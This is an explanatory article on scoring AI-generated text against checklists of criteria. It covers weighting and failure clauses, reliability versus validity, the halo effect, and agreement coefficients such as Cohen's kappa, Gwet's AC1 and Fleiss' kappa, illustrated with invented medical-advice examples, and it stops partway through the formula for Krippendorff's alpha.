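# Human rating of AI-generated text against multiple criteria: agreement between raters and the cost of scale

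## What it means to score generated text against a checklist

In checklist rating, people read each piece of AI-generated text and score it on a list of stated criteria, and a researcher combines their scores into a measure of quality. The method suits open-ended writing, such as medical advice, legal analysis and summaries, where many different answers can be good and a program can't simply compare a reply with an answer key. Its two standing difficulties are that different people may score the same text differently, and that each added criterion takes time, so a team with fixed hours rates fewer texts.

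In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot about a two-day headache and asks which painkiller to take. The reply recommends paracetamol, gives the adult maximum of 4 grams a day, and advises checking the label of anything else the user is taking. Two people score the reply against a checklist, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Criterion (invented example) | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| States when to seek emergency care | 0 | 0 |
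| Gives a safe maximum dose | 1 | 1 |
| Warns about other medicines | 1 | 0 |
| Uses words a layperson would understand | 1 | 1 |

The reply is one output. Each line of the table is a criterion, and the four lines, together with the rules for scoring and combining them, form the checklist, which much of the literature calls a rubric. The people who score are raters. N is the number of outputs in a study, K is the number of raters per output and C is the number of criteria per output. Here N is 1, K is 2 and C is 4, which makes eight scores. The raters disagree on one criterion. Rater A took "check the label" as a warning about other medicines, while rater B wanted the reply to say that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol.

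In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians scored replies written by a chatbot and by clinicians for qualities including clinical accuracy, actionability and empathy. The replies answered questions about diabetes patients' glucose readings.

In *Autorubric*, a software framework for checklist scoring, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) prefer a separate score for each criterion to a single mark out of ten for the whole reply, because separate scores reduce the risk that a rater's impression of one quality affects the judgement of another. Separate scores also let a researcher see which criteria raters disagree on.

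### Scales, and criteria general or specific

A yes/no criterion has the smallest possible set of answers. An ordered scale has ranked grades, such as 1 to 5 for clarity. The step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, but anyone who averages the grades assumes the steps are equal. An unordered scale sorts outputs into categories.

One checklist can mix different types of criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch built a set of 100 chatbot conversations with a yes/no criterion for factual accuracy, ordered scales for satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity, and an unordered scale for response length. A reply can be too brief or too wordy, so the researcher has to assign each length category a value by hand before adding it to a total.

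Criteria also differ in how many prompts they apply to. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) proposes nine criteria for any long answer, including completeness, grammar and factuality. Automatic tools, not people, supply the scores. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), legal and financial professionals wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each prompt. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, has 93 criteria that apply to every task and 36 more that apply only to some.

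When the same general criteria apply to every prompt, raters learn them only once, and scores on different prompts stay roughly comparable. But a criterion such as "is accurate" requires the rater to know what accuracy means for each question. A criterion written for one prompt can state the requirement, such as "gives a maximum of 4 grams a day", but someone qualified has to write it. Akyürek and colleagues needed 182 professionals to produce 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. When each task has its own criteria, a score of 70% on one need not mean the same as 70% on another.

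### From criterion scores to a total

The simplest total is the share of criteria that the output meets. Many checklists add weights, as in the formula that *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives for the usual practice:

total = (sum of each criterion's weight × its score) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault and subtracts points when that fault is present. It adds nothing to the divisor, so the best possible score stays at 1. Akyürek and colleagues use whole-number weights from −10 to 10, excluding zero. Their experts first choose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level, which is meant to make the weights less erratic. A penalty can push the sum below zero, so researchers commonly clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.

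The choice of rule matters a good deal. In a hypothetical example, the four headache criteria have invented weights of 8, 6, 4 and 2, in the order of the table above. A fifth criterion subtracts 5 points if the reply recommends a needless brain scan, and both raters judge that it does.

| Rule (invented example) | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Weights 8, 6, 4, 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
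| Same weights, minus 5 for the needless scan | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Failing on emergency care fails the output | 0 | 0 |

Giving every criterion equal weight is itself a judgement about importance. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes two ways this can make scores misleading: several minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one, and overlapping criteria can count the same merit more than once. In one example, about working longer hours, a reply that explained both benefits and drawbacks scored lower than a less informative reply whose recommendation met three overlapping criteria. *MBABench-2.0* partly addresses these problems by fixing each category's weight in advance, so a category does not gain weight by having more criteria. Its individual criteria range from 0.08% of the total, for the right file extension, to 10.36%, for the accuracy of the final calculation.

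Weights cannot fix every problem, because a weighted sum assumes that each criterion contributes independently of the rest. *ExecRubrics* identifies this assumption, and the headache example shows how it can fail. A clear explanation of a dangerous dose is worse than a muddled one, yet the sum gives it extra points for clarity. A useful check from *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) is to calculate how much of the score an output could keep if it failed one essential requirement and met all the others. An answer that never mentions emergency care could keep 75% under equal weights and 60% under the invented ones. Most clinicians would presumably find both figures too high.

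Heavier penalties have a limited effect because, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) observes, an output can win back lost points by adding more content that earns credit. The paper instead proposes a failure clause, which cancels the credit for a whole group of criteria if the output meets a certain condition, such as delaying urgent care, regardless of what else it contains.

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), a benchmark of 223 professional tasks, gives each task five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" and five "ideal". An output that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. One that passes them all scores 0.40, plus 0.35 times the share of good-to-have criteria it meets, plus 0.25 times the share of ideal ones. A task about drafting an improvement plan for an employee who is likely to sue best illustrates Maloo's reasoning. A single badly chosen goal gives the employee's lawyer an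 opening, even if the other goals are good. The best model passed the mandatory criteria on only 27.9% of tasks. Outputs that scored zero still met about half of the remaining criteria, for which an ordinary sum would have given them credit.

Giving a zero to any output that fails a mandatory criterion makes scores less reliable. Suppose a rater wrongly fails a sound output on any one mandatory criterion 5% of the time, independently across criteria. With five such criteria, the rater gives a zero to about 23% of the outputs that deserve to pass (1 − 0.95⁵). The same mistake would take only a few points off a weighted sum, so mandatory criteria need to be the ones raters judge most reliably.

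### Agreement, consistency and validity

Even if raters A and B had matched on every line, they could both have been wrong. The next example uses four more invented replies to the headache question, scored only on whether they give a safe maximum dose.

| What the reply says (invented example) | Rater A | Rater B | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly: no more than 4 grams a day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
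| Firmly: no more than 6 grams a day | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hesitantly: probably 4 grams, but check the packet | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives no figure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The raters agree on all four outputs, so any agreement coefficient would be at its maximum. But they are right on only two, no better than chance. Both responded to a confident tone, and comparing their scores cannot reveal an error they share. Real readers make a similar mistake. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants judged low-accuracy AI answers to be valid, trustworthy and complete, and on average rated them about as highly as doctors' answers. Recruiting more such participants would not have corrected the ratings.

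Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which independent raters give the same scores to the same outputs. Validity is the extent to which the scores measure the quality they are supposed to measure. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are perfectly consistent but wrong. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* (Tavakol and Dennick, 2011) states that an instrument cannot be valid unless it is reliable, but can be reliable without being valid. Low agreement between raters is therefore a reason to doubt their scores, but high agreement removes only that one reason for doubt.

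Cronbach's alpha, the subject of Tavakol and Dennick's paper, measures something else again: internal consistency, or how far the criteria on a list rise and fall together from one output to the next. For C criteria,

alpha = C/(C − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single criteria ÷ variance of their total)

Cronbach's alpha is 0 when scores on the criteria are unrelated, because the variance of the total score then equals the sum of the criteria's separate variances. It approaches 1 when the scores vary together, which makes the variance of the total much larger than that sum. Alpha can be calculated from one rater's scores, so it doesn't measure whether a second rater would agree. It will also be high if a rater forms a general impression of each text and scores every criterion to match.

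Alpha also grows with the length of the list. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* repeats a standard demonstration with a scale that covers three independent dimensions and has weak correlations of 0.30. Its alpha is 0.28 with six questions and 0.64 with 18. Tavakol and Dennick add that a value above 0.90 may mean that some questions repeat others in different words. This is a reason to question the habit of treating a high alpha as a sign of a good checklist. Safe dosing and plain language are different qualities, so they don't need to correlate for a checklist to cover both. Overlapping criteria raise alpha but distort the total score.

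Part of the confusion comes from the arithmetic. A researcher can put raters where the formula has criteria, and alpha then does measure consistency among raters. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that the result equals one form of the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in scores that reflects real differences between the things rated, calculated for the average of all the raters. (Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient, shares only the name.)

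Both uses appear in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), in which physicians scored AI-written summaries of patient notes on nine attributes. The overall Cronbach's alpha of 0.879 measures consistency between attributes. The paper also reports alphas for eight individual attributes, seven of which are identical to the attribute's intraclass correlation. Consistency between attributes can't be calculated from a single attribute, so those eight alphas almost certainly measure consistency between raters.

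Evidence of validity has to come from outside the grid of scores. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply measurement theory from the social sciences to the evaluation of generative AI. They treat the instructions to raters and the rule for combining scores as parts of the measuring instrument, and every part is open to question. They set out several kinds of evidence. Subject experts can judge whether the criteria cover what matters and whether the combining rule reflects how the parts relate to the whole. Researchers can compare the scores with those from an already validated instrument, or test whether the scores predict outcomes they should predict.

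The study of patient-note summaries used some evidence of this sort. A panel of nine specialists revised the attributes over three rounds. The finished instrument distinguished summaries by a strong model with error-free instructions from summaries by weaker models with instructions that induced mistakes. This is a fair minimum test, but an instrument can pass it and still fail to rank two competent summaries correctly, which is the comparison most users need.

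### The number of scores

If K raters each score N outputs on C criteria, they produce N × K × C scores. With 100 outputs, two raters and four criteria, that is 800 scores. If the raters only have time for 800 and each score takes equally long, increasing one of the three numbers means reducing another. Doubling the checklist to eight criteria means halving the outputs to 50 or dropping to one rater, while adding a third rater to the original checklist leaves time for 66 outputs. Equal time per score is a simplification, since a rater reads each output once however many criteria there are.

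The number of scores grows quickly in actual studies. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports 6 × 50 × 12 × 3 = 10,800 human judgements, made by three students who each spent about six hours. They could work at that pace because C was 1, since they only had to decide whether an answer was correct. When criteria differ from prompt to prompt, the number of scores one rater must give is the total number of criteria across all prompts, multiplied by the number of systems tested. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) has 3,934 criteria across 100 tasks, which makes 15,736 scores for four system configurations. Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models on 19,356 criteria, so a single rater would have to give 387,120 scores to cover everything once. Both studies used a model grader, a language model that applies the checklist in place of a person, for most of the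 scoring. Akyürek and colleagues had experts score replies to only 101 of the tasks.

When people do the rating, the easiest number to cut is K, the number of raters. Going from two raters to one halves the work without changing the sample or the checklist, but then there is no way to find out whether another rater would have given the same scores.

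## How the wording and format of criteria affect agreement

Two raters may disagree about an output because they read the criterion differently. Rewording the criterion is cheaper than paying another rater, so it is a natural fix to try first. A popular approach is to replace a broad question, such as "Is the answer complete?", with several narrow yes-or-no questions.

### From one broad question to four narrow ones

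Suppose raters A and B score the headache reply from the first section for completeness on a scale from 1 to 5, and A gives it 4 while B gives it 2. They may disagree about what a complete answer contains, if B expects advice on emergency care and A doesn't. Or they may both notice that this advice is missing but disagree about whether to deduct one point or three.

The research team splits the question by first deciding what a complete answer must contain. It writes one yes-or-no question for each part, worded so that "yes" always means a better answer, and removes any question that repeats another or concerns a different quality, such as tone. The share of questions answered "yes" replaces the five-point score.

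| Question (invented example) | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply name a painkiller? | 1 | 1 |
| Does it give a maximum daily dose? | 1 | 1 |
| Does it say that other products may contain paracetamol? | 0 | 0 |
| Does it list symptoms that need emergency care? | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The list defines what counts as complete, so raters don't have to decide what separates a 2 from a 4. The third question also settles an earlier disagreement, in which A accepted "check the label" as a warning about other medicines and B did not. That criterion was already yes/no, so the problem was its wording.

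Splitting a question moves part of the judgement from the raters to whoever writes the checklist. Here, the raters still disagree about emergency care, but the checklist's writer settled that disagreement in B's favour and made emergency care worth a quarter of the total.

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024; presented at EMNLP 2025) turned this procedure into a general method. People choose the qualities, divide them into parts and write a few questions. A language model then adds variations and more detailed versions, and filters out questions that overlap or stray from the quality. For the relevance of a summary, five original questions grew into 26. People do the first steps because models working alone mixed up qualities such as coherence and fluency.

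A longer list also reduces the effect of any one misreading on the total score, which *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) calls an "error buffer". If two raters disagree on one question out of four, their totals differ by 0.25, but with 20 questions the difference is only 0.05. Raters' totals can therefore be closer even if the raters agree no more often on any single question.

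Some criteria stay vague even when they are split into yes/no questions. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song et al., 2024) splits 500 instructions for language models into 2,250 such questions. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, and raters can check much of the response by counting. Another is to write a questionnaire that helps guests write reviews, and one of the three yes/no questions for rating the response is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to agree on what "helpful" means.

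### Tests with model graders

Lee and colleagues tested the use of yes/no questions mainly on language models, not people. Twelve models scored summaries and chatbot replies, first by giving each quality a single score, usually from 1 to 5 for summaries and 1 to 3 for chatbot replies, and then by answering between 20 and 35 yes/no questions per quality. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was higher with yes/no questions than with single scores, rising from 0.09 to 0.48 for summaries and from 0.06 to 0.45 for chatbot replies.

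The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 0.45. This is higher than the gain of 0.39 on each dataset, and seems to be an average over several overlapping groups of models. The choice of coefficient affects the gain even more. By Fleiss' kappa, another chance-corrected measure, agreement on chatbot replies rose only from 0.34 to 0.45. Even with yes/no questions, the smallest models agreed poorly, with alphas of 0.24 and 0.17.

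Lee and colleagues tested whether the gain came merely from having two possible answers by converting the five-point scores for summaries into "high" and "low". Alpha rose from 0.09 to 0.11 and kappa from 0.19 to 0.28, both far short of the 0.48 that the checklist reached, so most of the gain came from the questions rather than the smaller scale. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions, reports a similar pattern. Scores from different model graders had a correlation of 0.35 when the models rated broad qualities and 0.82 when they used a fixed checklist for each question. That checklist allowed a "partial" verdict, so its answers were not limited to yes or no.

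Raw agreement rises when a criterion has fewer possible answers, so yes/no criteria can look more reliable than they are. In the chatbot test by Rao and Callison-Burch, a model grader matched the reference label on 87% of outputs for factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion, and on 38% to 58% for the four ordered scales. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.72 for naturalness, one of the ordered scales, and 0.64 for factual accuracy. These two figures were calculated with different versions of kappa, so they don't establish a ranking, but they are a reason not to assume that a criterion is reliable because it has only two answers.

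### Tests with human raters

Lee and colleagues collected little evidence on whether people benefit in the same way. Three raters applied the relevance questions to 100 summaries and reached a kappa of 0.53. They didn't also score the summaries from 1 to 5, so the study can't show that the questions improved agreement. Lee and colleagues cite a kappa of about 0.7 among the original raters of this set of summaries, who used five-point scales. If anything, that favours the five-point scales, although the raters and conditions differed.

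Qin and colleagues had three language-processing experts rate five models' replies to 50 instructions, first from 1 to 5 and then with yes/no questions. For every pair of replies, the researchers worked out which one each expert's scores favoured. Kappa for these preferences was 0.28 with the five-point scores and 0.53 with the yes/no questions. Because the five-point round always came first, practice and familiarity with the replies may explain some of the gain.

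*LMUnit* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) also reports a controlled study in which expert raters agreed more when they judged replies against explicit tests than when they gave ordinary preference ratings. *LMUnit* builds on *TICK* (2024), in which a language model writes the criteria.

A team can also narrow a judgement by asking about smaller pieces of text instead of narrower qualities. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) studied ratings of faithfulness, meaning whether the source document supports what a summary states. For each of 120 long summaries, three raters scored the whole text and three marked each clause as supported or unsupported. The researchers averaged the clause marks and converted both sets of scores to a 100-point scale. With clause marking, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for summaries of science fiction stories, and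 from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of biomedical articles.

The design probably exaggerates the benefit. The whole-summary scores for the stories came from an earlier study with different raters, and an average over many clauses tends to vary less than a single mark because each error counts for less. Even so, the clause marks gave more precise estimates of each summarisation system's quality, and both methods ranked the systems in the same order. *Rethinking Scientific Summarization Evaluation* (2024) reports a similar result, with a narrower spread in human scores (an interquartile range of 0.26 against 0.40) and an unchanged ranking.

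Neither study of summaries shows whether the benefit extends to other qualities. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested three qualities and found that splitting answers into sentences can also lower agreement. Six physicians rated answers to real patients' questions, with three physicians for each answer. In some batches they rated whole answers, and in others one highlighted sentence at a time. The table gives their agreement as Randolph's kappa, with two figures for sentences because the sentence scores were processed in two ways.

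| Criterion | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on where the evidence is. A physician can check one factual claim against medical knowledge without much help from the rest of the answer. Relevance depends on how a sentence serves the whole answer, and no single sentence shows that a warning is missing. The physicians used a five-point scale in both conditions, so yes/no questions can't explain these results. Part of the rise in agreement on correctness may come from the coefficient, since Randolph's kappa doesn't adjust for how common each rating is and will be high wherever nearly every sentence is correct. That doesn't explain the drop in agreement on relevance, and this drop is a good reason not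 to split every criterion by default.

### A refined rubric for German, and why the comparison is weak

*DETECT* (Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues, 2025) presents a revised guide for scoring simplified versions of German sentences. Under an earlier guide for English, raters gave one score, in steps of 25, that covered simplicity, preserved meaning and fluency together. The new guide defines these three qualities more clearly. Raters score each one from 0 to 100, and a formula combines the scores. Three native speakers rated 360 outputs, and their agreement on the total score had an alpha of 0.75, compared with 0.32 in the earlier English study.

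This comparison can't establish that the new guide is better, though it may well be. The language, the sentences, the systems that simplified them and the raters all changed along with the guide. The mix of outputs can change alpha by itself, because raters agree more easily when some outputs are plainly good and others plainly bad. For a controlled test, researchers would have to give the same outputs to two randomly chosen groups of raters, one with each guide.

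Agreement on the separate qualities is another reason for caution. Alpha was 0.78 for preserved meaning but only 0.37 for simplicity and 0.38 for fluency, close to the old figure of 0.32. Raters agree more on the total partly because of its formula. If any of the three scores is below 25, the total equals the lowest score, so a sentence that has lost its meaning gets a low total whatever the raters think of its style. Otherwise, meaning and simplicity each count for 40% and fluency for 20%. Scores for meaning varied the most and had a correlation of 0.88 with the total. The total's alpha of 0.75 therefore seems to reflect agreement about meaning more than a general improvement in the criteria.

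### The halo effect

A rater who likes an output overall may score it generously on every criterion, even those on which it is weak. Splitting a quality into more questions doesn't necessarily prevent this halo effect, because the rater's overall impression can influence every answer.

Correlations between criteria can reveal whether a rater is recording the same general impression under each one. When two criteria measure different qualities, some outputs should score high on one and low on the other. If the rater is repeating a general impression, the scores rise and fall together and the correlation approaches 1.

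In *DETECT*, three language models and three people scored the same simplified sentences. The models' averaged scores for simplicity correlated at 0.82 with those for preserved meaning and at 0.94 with those for fluency. The human raters' scores for simplicity and preserved meaning correlated at 0.25. A low correlation makes sense here, because writers often simplify a sentence by leaving something out. The human raters also agreed poorly about simplicity, which lowers the correlation, but a standard correction for inconsistent scoring raises it only to about 0.33. The texts themselves therefore don't seem to explain the models' 0.82. The most likely explanation is a halo effect, although the models may also have misunderstood what "simplicity" meant.

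Without such a comparison, a high correlation is harder to interpret, since a good system may write sentences that are both clearer and more accurate. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) gives an idea of what is normal for human ratings. Across six text-generation tasks, most pairs of criteria had correlations below 0.5. The highest, 0.76, was between how interesting and how enjoyable a chatbot's replies were, which may be almost the same thing.

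The halo effect can lower agreement on every criterion when raters form different impressions of a text, and raise it when they form the same one, as in the first section, where a confident tone misled both rater A and rater B. A team that removes the halo effect may therefore find that its raters agree less, even though their scores have become more accurate.

One way to weaken the effect is to score criteria separately. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a competition for systems that turn data into sentences. The organisers collected ratings of naturalness and overall quality in separate tasks to reduce the correlation between them. People who rated naturalness did not see the data, so they couldn't mark a sentence down for factual errors. The organisers collected only separate ratings, so the competition did not directly compare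 separate and joint scoring.

The evidence is mixed on whether model graders should score criteria separately. Rao and Callison-Burch have the model assess each criterion in a separate request, as a precaution against the halo effect. In a pilot test, Lee and colleagues found no noticeable difference in performance between asking questions one at a time and asking several together. Separate requests are easy for a model, but a person who scores one criterion at a time has to reread every output for each criterion. A team could instead give different criteria to different raters, so that one person's impression of an output doesn't affect all its scores. This would save little reading time, because each rater would still have to read every output.

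### What splitting can lose

A checklist measures only the qualities that its author thought of. Under the four narrow questions, a reply to the headache question gains no points for sensibly asking whether the user is pregnant and loses none for being needlessly frightening. Raters who follow the list will still agree on the score, so their agreement doesn't show that anything is missing.

An author can also improve agreement by asking for something easier to see but less important. For example, changing "gives a safe maximum dose" to "gives a maximum dose" would probably raise agreement but make the criterion worse. Almost anyone can tell whether a reply gives a maximum daily dose, but a reply that gives 6 grams would meet the new criterion, and a rater needs medical knowledge to see that this figure is dangerous.

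Yes/no questions also miss differences of degree. Under the rules of Qin and colleagues, a response that should contain ten one-sentence reviews fails if one review runs to two sentences, just as it would if all ten were too long. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with long texts, where the first half may be good and the second half poor. They also found that chatbot replies that made poor use of their source material all scored low on strict yes/no questions, which made it hard to tell a poor reply from a very poor one.

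Agreement on individual answers can be high when raters cannot tell good outputs from bad. Suppose 95% of summaries pass a question about spelling and 95% fail a question about historical background. Two raters who answer at random, but at those rates, would have a kappa of 0 on each question. If a researcher pools the answers to both questions, kappa rises to 0.81 because the raters agree about which question is harder to pass. This effect may have contributed to the checklist results in *CheckEval*. Its alpha and kappa values are almost identical, which suggests that Lee and colleagues calculated them from pooled yes/no answers. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting agreement for each question and for the total.

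A team has to test whether the narrow questions add up to the original quality. Lee and colleagues compared people's checklist totals with the original five-point ratings of 20 summaries and found a correlation of 0.69. With so few summaries, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 0.87, so the two methods could be measuring nearly the same thing or quite different things. A simple precaution is to have raters give one overall score before they see the narrow questions. If an output scores well on the checklist but badly overall, the rater's reason may point to a criterion missing from the checklist.

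## How agreement between raters is calculated

Percent agreement is the share of outputs to which two raters give the same score. It is easy to understand, but raters can often agree without reading anything. If two people each pass a random 94% of a chatbot's replies, they will agree on about 89% of them. Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and similar coefficients are designed to correct for this chance agreement. They estimate it in different ways, so the same scores can look reliable or nearly worthless depending on which coefficient is used.

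### Cohen's kappa, worked through

In an invented example, two raters judge 100 outputs on the criterion "contains no unsafe advice".

| First sample (invented) | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| A: no | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The raters agree on 92 outputs, so observed agreement, written p_o, is 0.92. To estimate chance agreement, p_e, Cohen's kappa assumes that each rater keeps the same overall rate of "yes" but scores without regard to the text. Both raters say "yes" 94% of the time. By chance they would both say "yes" to 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of the outputs and both say "no" to 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, which makes p_e 0.887. Then

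kappa = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e) = (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would give, and a negative value means less.

Suppose the same raters score a second sample in which unsafe advice is common. They both say "yes" to 46 outputs, both say "no" to 46, and disagree on eight, as before. Observed agreement is still 0.92. But each rater now says "yes" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84.

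Counting disagreements makes the gap easier to see, because kappa also equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreements to those expected by chance. In the second sample, chance would produce 50 disagreements and the raters had eight, which is 84% fewer. In the first, chance would produce only about 11, because two people who nearly always say "yes" rarely differ, so the raters' eight disagreements were only about three fewer than expected.

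If one rater passes every output, kappa is zero whatever the other rater does. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), in which two people checked the results of a system that tracks AI harms through social media comments. They judged the vast majority of results correct, and kappa was 0.000 in subsets where one of them gave every result the same rating.

### The dispute over prevalence

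Statisticians call this pattern of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and they disagree about whether it is a fault.

Defenders of kappa can argue that 0.29 fairly describes how well the raters identify unsafe advice. In the first sample, each rater flagged six outputs as unsafe, but only two outputs were on both lists, so a team looking for dangerous replies would get a mostly different list depending on which rater it hired. The raters' agreement on the other 90 outputs is weak evidence of reliability, since most of them may have been so plainly harmless that anyone would have passed them.

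Critics answer that the raters disagreed equally rarely in both samples, and that raters can't control how many unsafe outputs a sample contains. Suppose each rater gives the wrong score to 10% of outputs, independently of the others and whether or not the output is safe. Kappa will be about 0.64 if half the outputs are unsafe, but about 0.25 if only 5% are.

Kappa is also unstable when failures are rare. In the first sample, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.46 if both raters had answered "no" instead of "yes" on two of the outputs. It would have dropped to −0.04 if they had both answered "yes" on the two outputs where they both answered "no".

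The example with 10% errors helps settle the matter by showing that the two sides are talking about different things. The raters are equally skilled in both samples, but their scores are less reliable in the skewed one. When half the outputs are unsafe, 90% of those a rater flags are unsafe. When 5% are unsafe, that figure falls to 32%, because the rater wrongly flags more safe outputs than they correctly flag unsafe ones. Kappa is therefore a poor measure of a rater's skill but a reasonable measure of how much the scores in a particular sample can be trusted to tell outputs apart. A researcher can't compare two criteria by their kappas if one is met far more often than the other, because the criterion with the lower kappa may be just as well worded.

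### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different estimate of chance agreement. AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of Gwet's own handbook, presents the resulting coefficient, AC1, as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa. AC1 has the same form as kappa but another value of p_e. For q categories, where π is the share of all scores that fall in a category,

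p_e = (sum of π × (1 − π) over the categories) ÷ (q − 1)

With only "yes" and "no" as scores, the estimated chance agreement is 2 × π × (1 − π), where π is the share of "yes". This assumes that raters agree by chance only when they guess, and that they probably seldom guess if nearly all their scores fall in one category. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this estimate can never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's can approach 1.

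In the first sample, p_e is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) ÷ (1 − 0.113) = 0.91. In the second sample, p_e is 0.5 by either method, so AC1 and kappa are both 0.84. The first sample therefore has a slightly higher AC1 than the second but a much lower kappa.

A serious drawback of AC1 is that raters can score well on it without reading the outputs. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) simulated raters who chose "yes" at random 20% of the time. These raters averaged −0.01 on a kappa-type coefficient and 0.53 on AC1. Two people who said "yes" at random to 94% of outputs, the rate in the first sample, would have an expected AC1 of 0.87, so the real raters' 0.91 is only a small improvement on not reading at all. It lies 29% of the way from 0.87 to a perfect 1, which is the same value as kappa for that sample.

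Another alternative, PABAK, fixes chance agreement for a yes/no criterion at 0.5. This gives 2 × p_o − 1, or 0.84 for both samples. It is percent agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information.

In a balanced sample, the choice of agreement coefficient hardly matters. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), three people judged whether news articles expressed uncertainty about economic policy, and about 61% of the articles did. Observed agreement was 87.5%, kappa was 0.74, PABAK was 0.75 and AC1 was 0.76.

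The dispute is therefore about lopsided samples, where a high AC1 shouldn't be taken as an answer to a low kappa. *Move Fast and Mend Things* attributes its low kappas to prevalence, and takes its high AC1 and observed agreement as evidence of strong reliability. Prevalence does explain the kappas, but a checker who approved everything without looking would also have produced high agreement and a high AC1. The sample contains too few errors for any of these figures, including a kappa of zero, to show whether the checkers would have recognised them.

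### Agreement on "yes" and on "no"

A more informative step is to report agreement separately for each answer. Each figure is twice the number of shared answers, divided by the total number of times the two raters gave that answer:

agreement on "yes" = 2 × both yes ÷ (A's yes + B's yes)

agreement on "no" = 2 × both no ÷ (A's no + B's no)

In the first sample, these are 180 ÷ 188 = 0.96 and 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33.

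| Measure (invented samples) | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Agreement on "yes" | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Agreement on "no" | 0.33 | 0.92 |

The last two rows explain the difference between 0.29 and 0.91 without relying on any assumption about chance agreement. In the first sample, when one rater passes an output, the other nearly always does too (0.96), but when one rater fails an output, the other agrees only a third of the time (0.33). A team that uses the criterion to catch unsafe advice should worry about the low agreement on failures. If the team only wants to confirm that most outputs are safe, the high agreement on passes may be enough.

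These figures aren't corrected for chance, so they need to appear beside the prevalence. Raters who each said "no" to a random 6% of outputs would agree on about 6% of their "no" answers, so 0.33 is well above chance, though not good.

### More raters, missing scores and ordered scales

Cohen's kappa works only for two raters. With three or more, Fleiss' kappa averages agreement over all the pairs of raters. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) both give the formula. If K raters score output i, and n of them choose a given category, agreement on that output is

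P_i = (sum of n × (n − 1) over the categories) ÷ (K × (K − 1))

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on each output as the share of rater pairs that agree. If two raters out of three say "yes" and one says "no", agreement is one third, because one of the three possible pairs agrees. The average over all outputs is used as the observed agreement, p_o. Chance agreement is calculated by squaring each category's share of all scores and adding the squares.

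Suppose three raters score ten outputs. They all say "yes" to five, all say "no" to two, and split two to one in favour of "yes" on the other three. Average agreement is (7 × 1 + 3 × ⅓) ÷ 10 = 0.80. Of the 30 scores, 21 are "yes", so chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and Fleiss' kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of scores for every output, though not necessarily from the same people. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't have this restriction. Its formula is

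alpha = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

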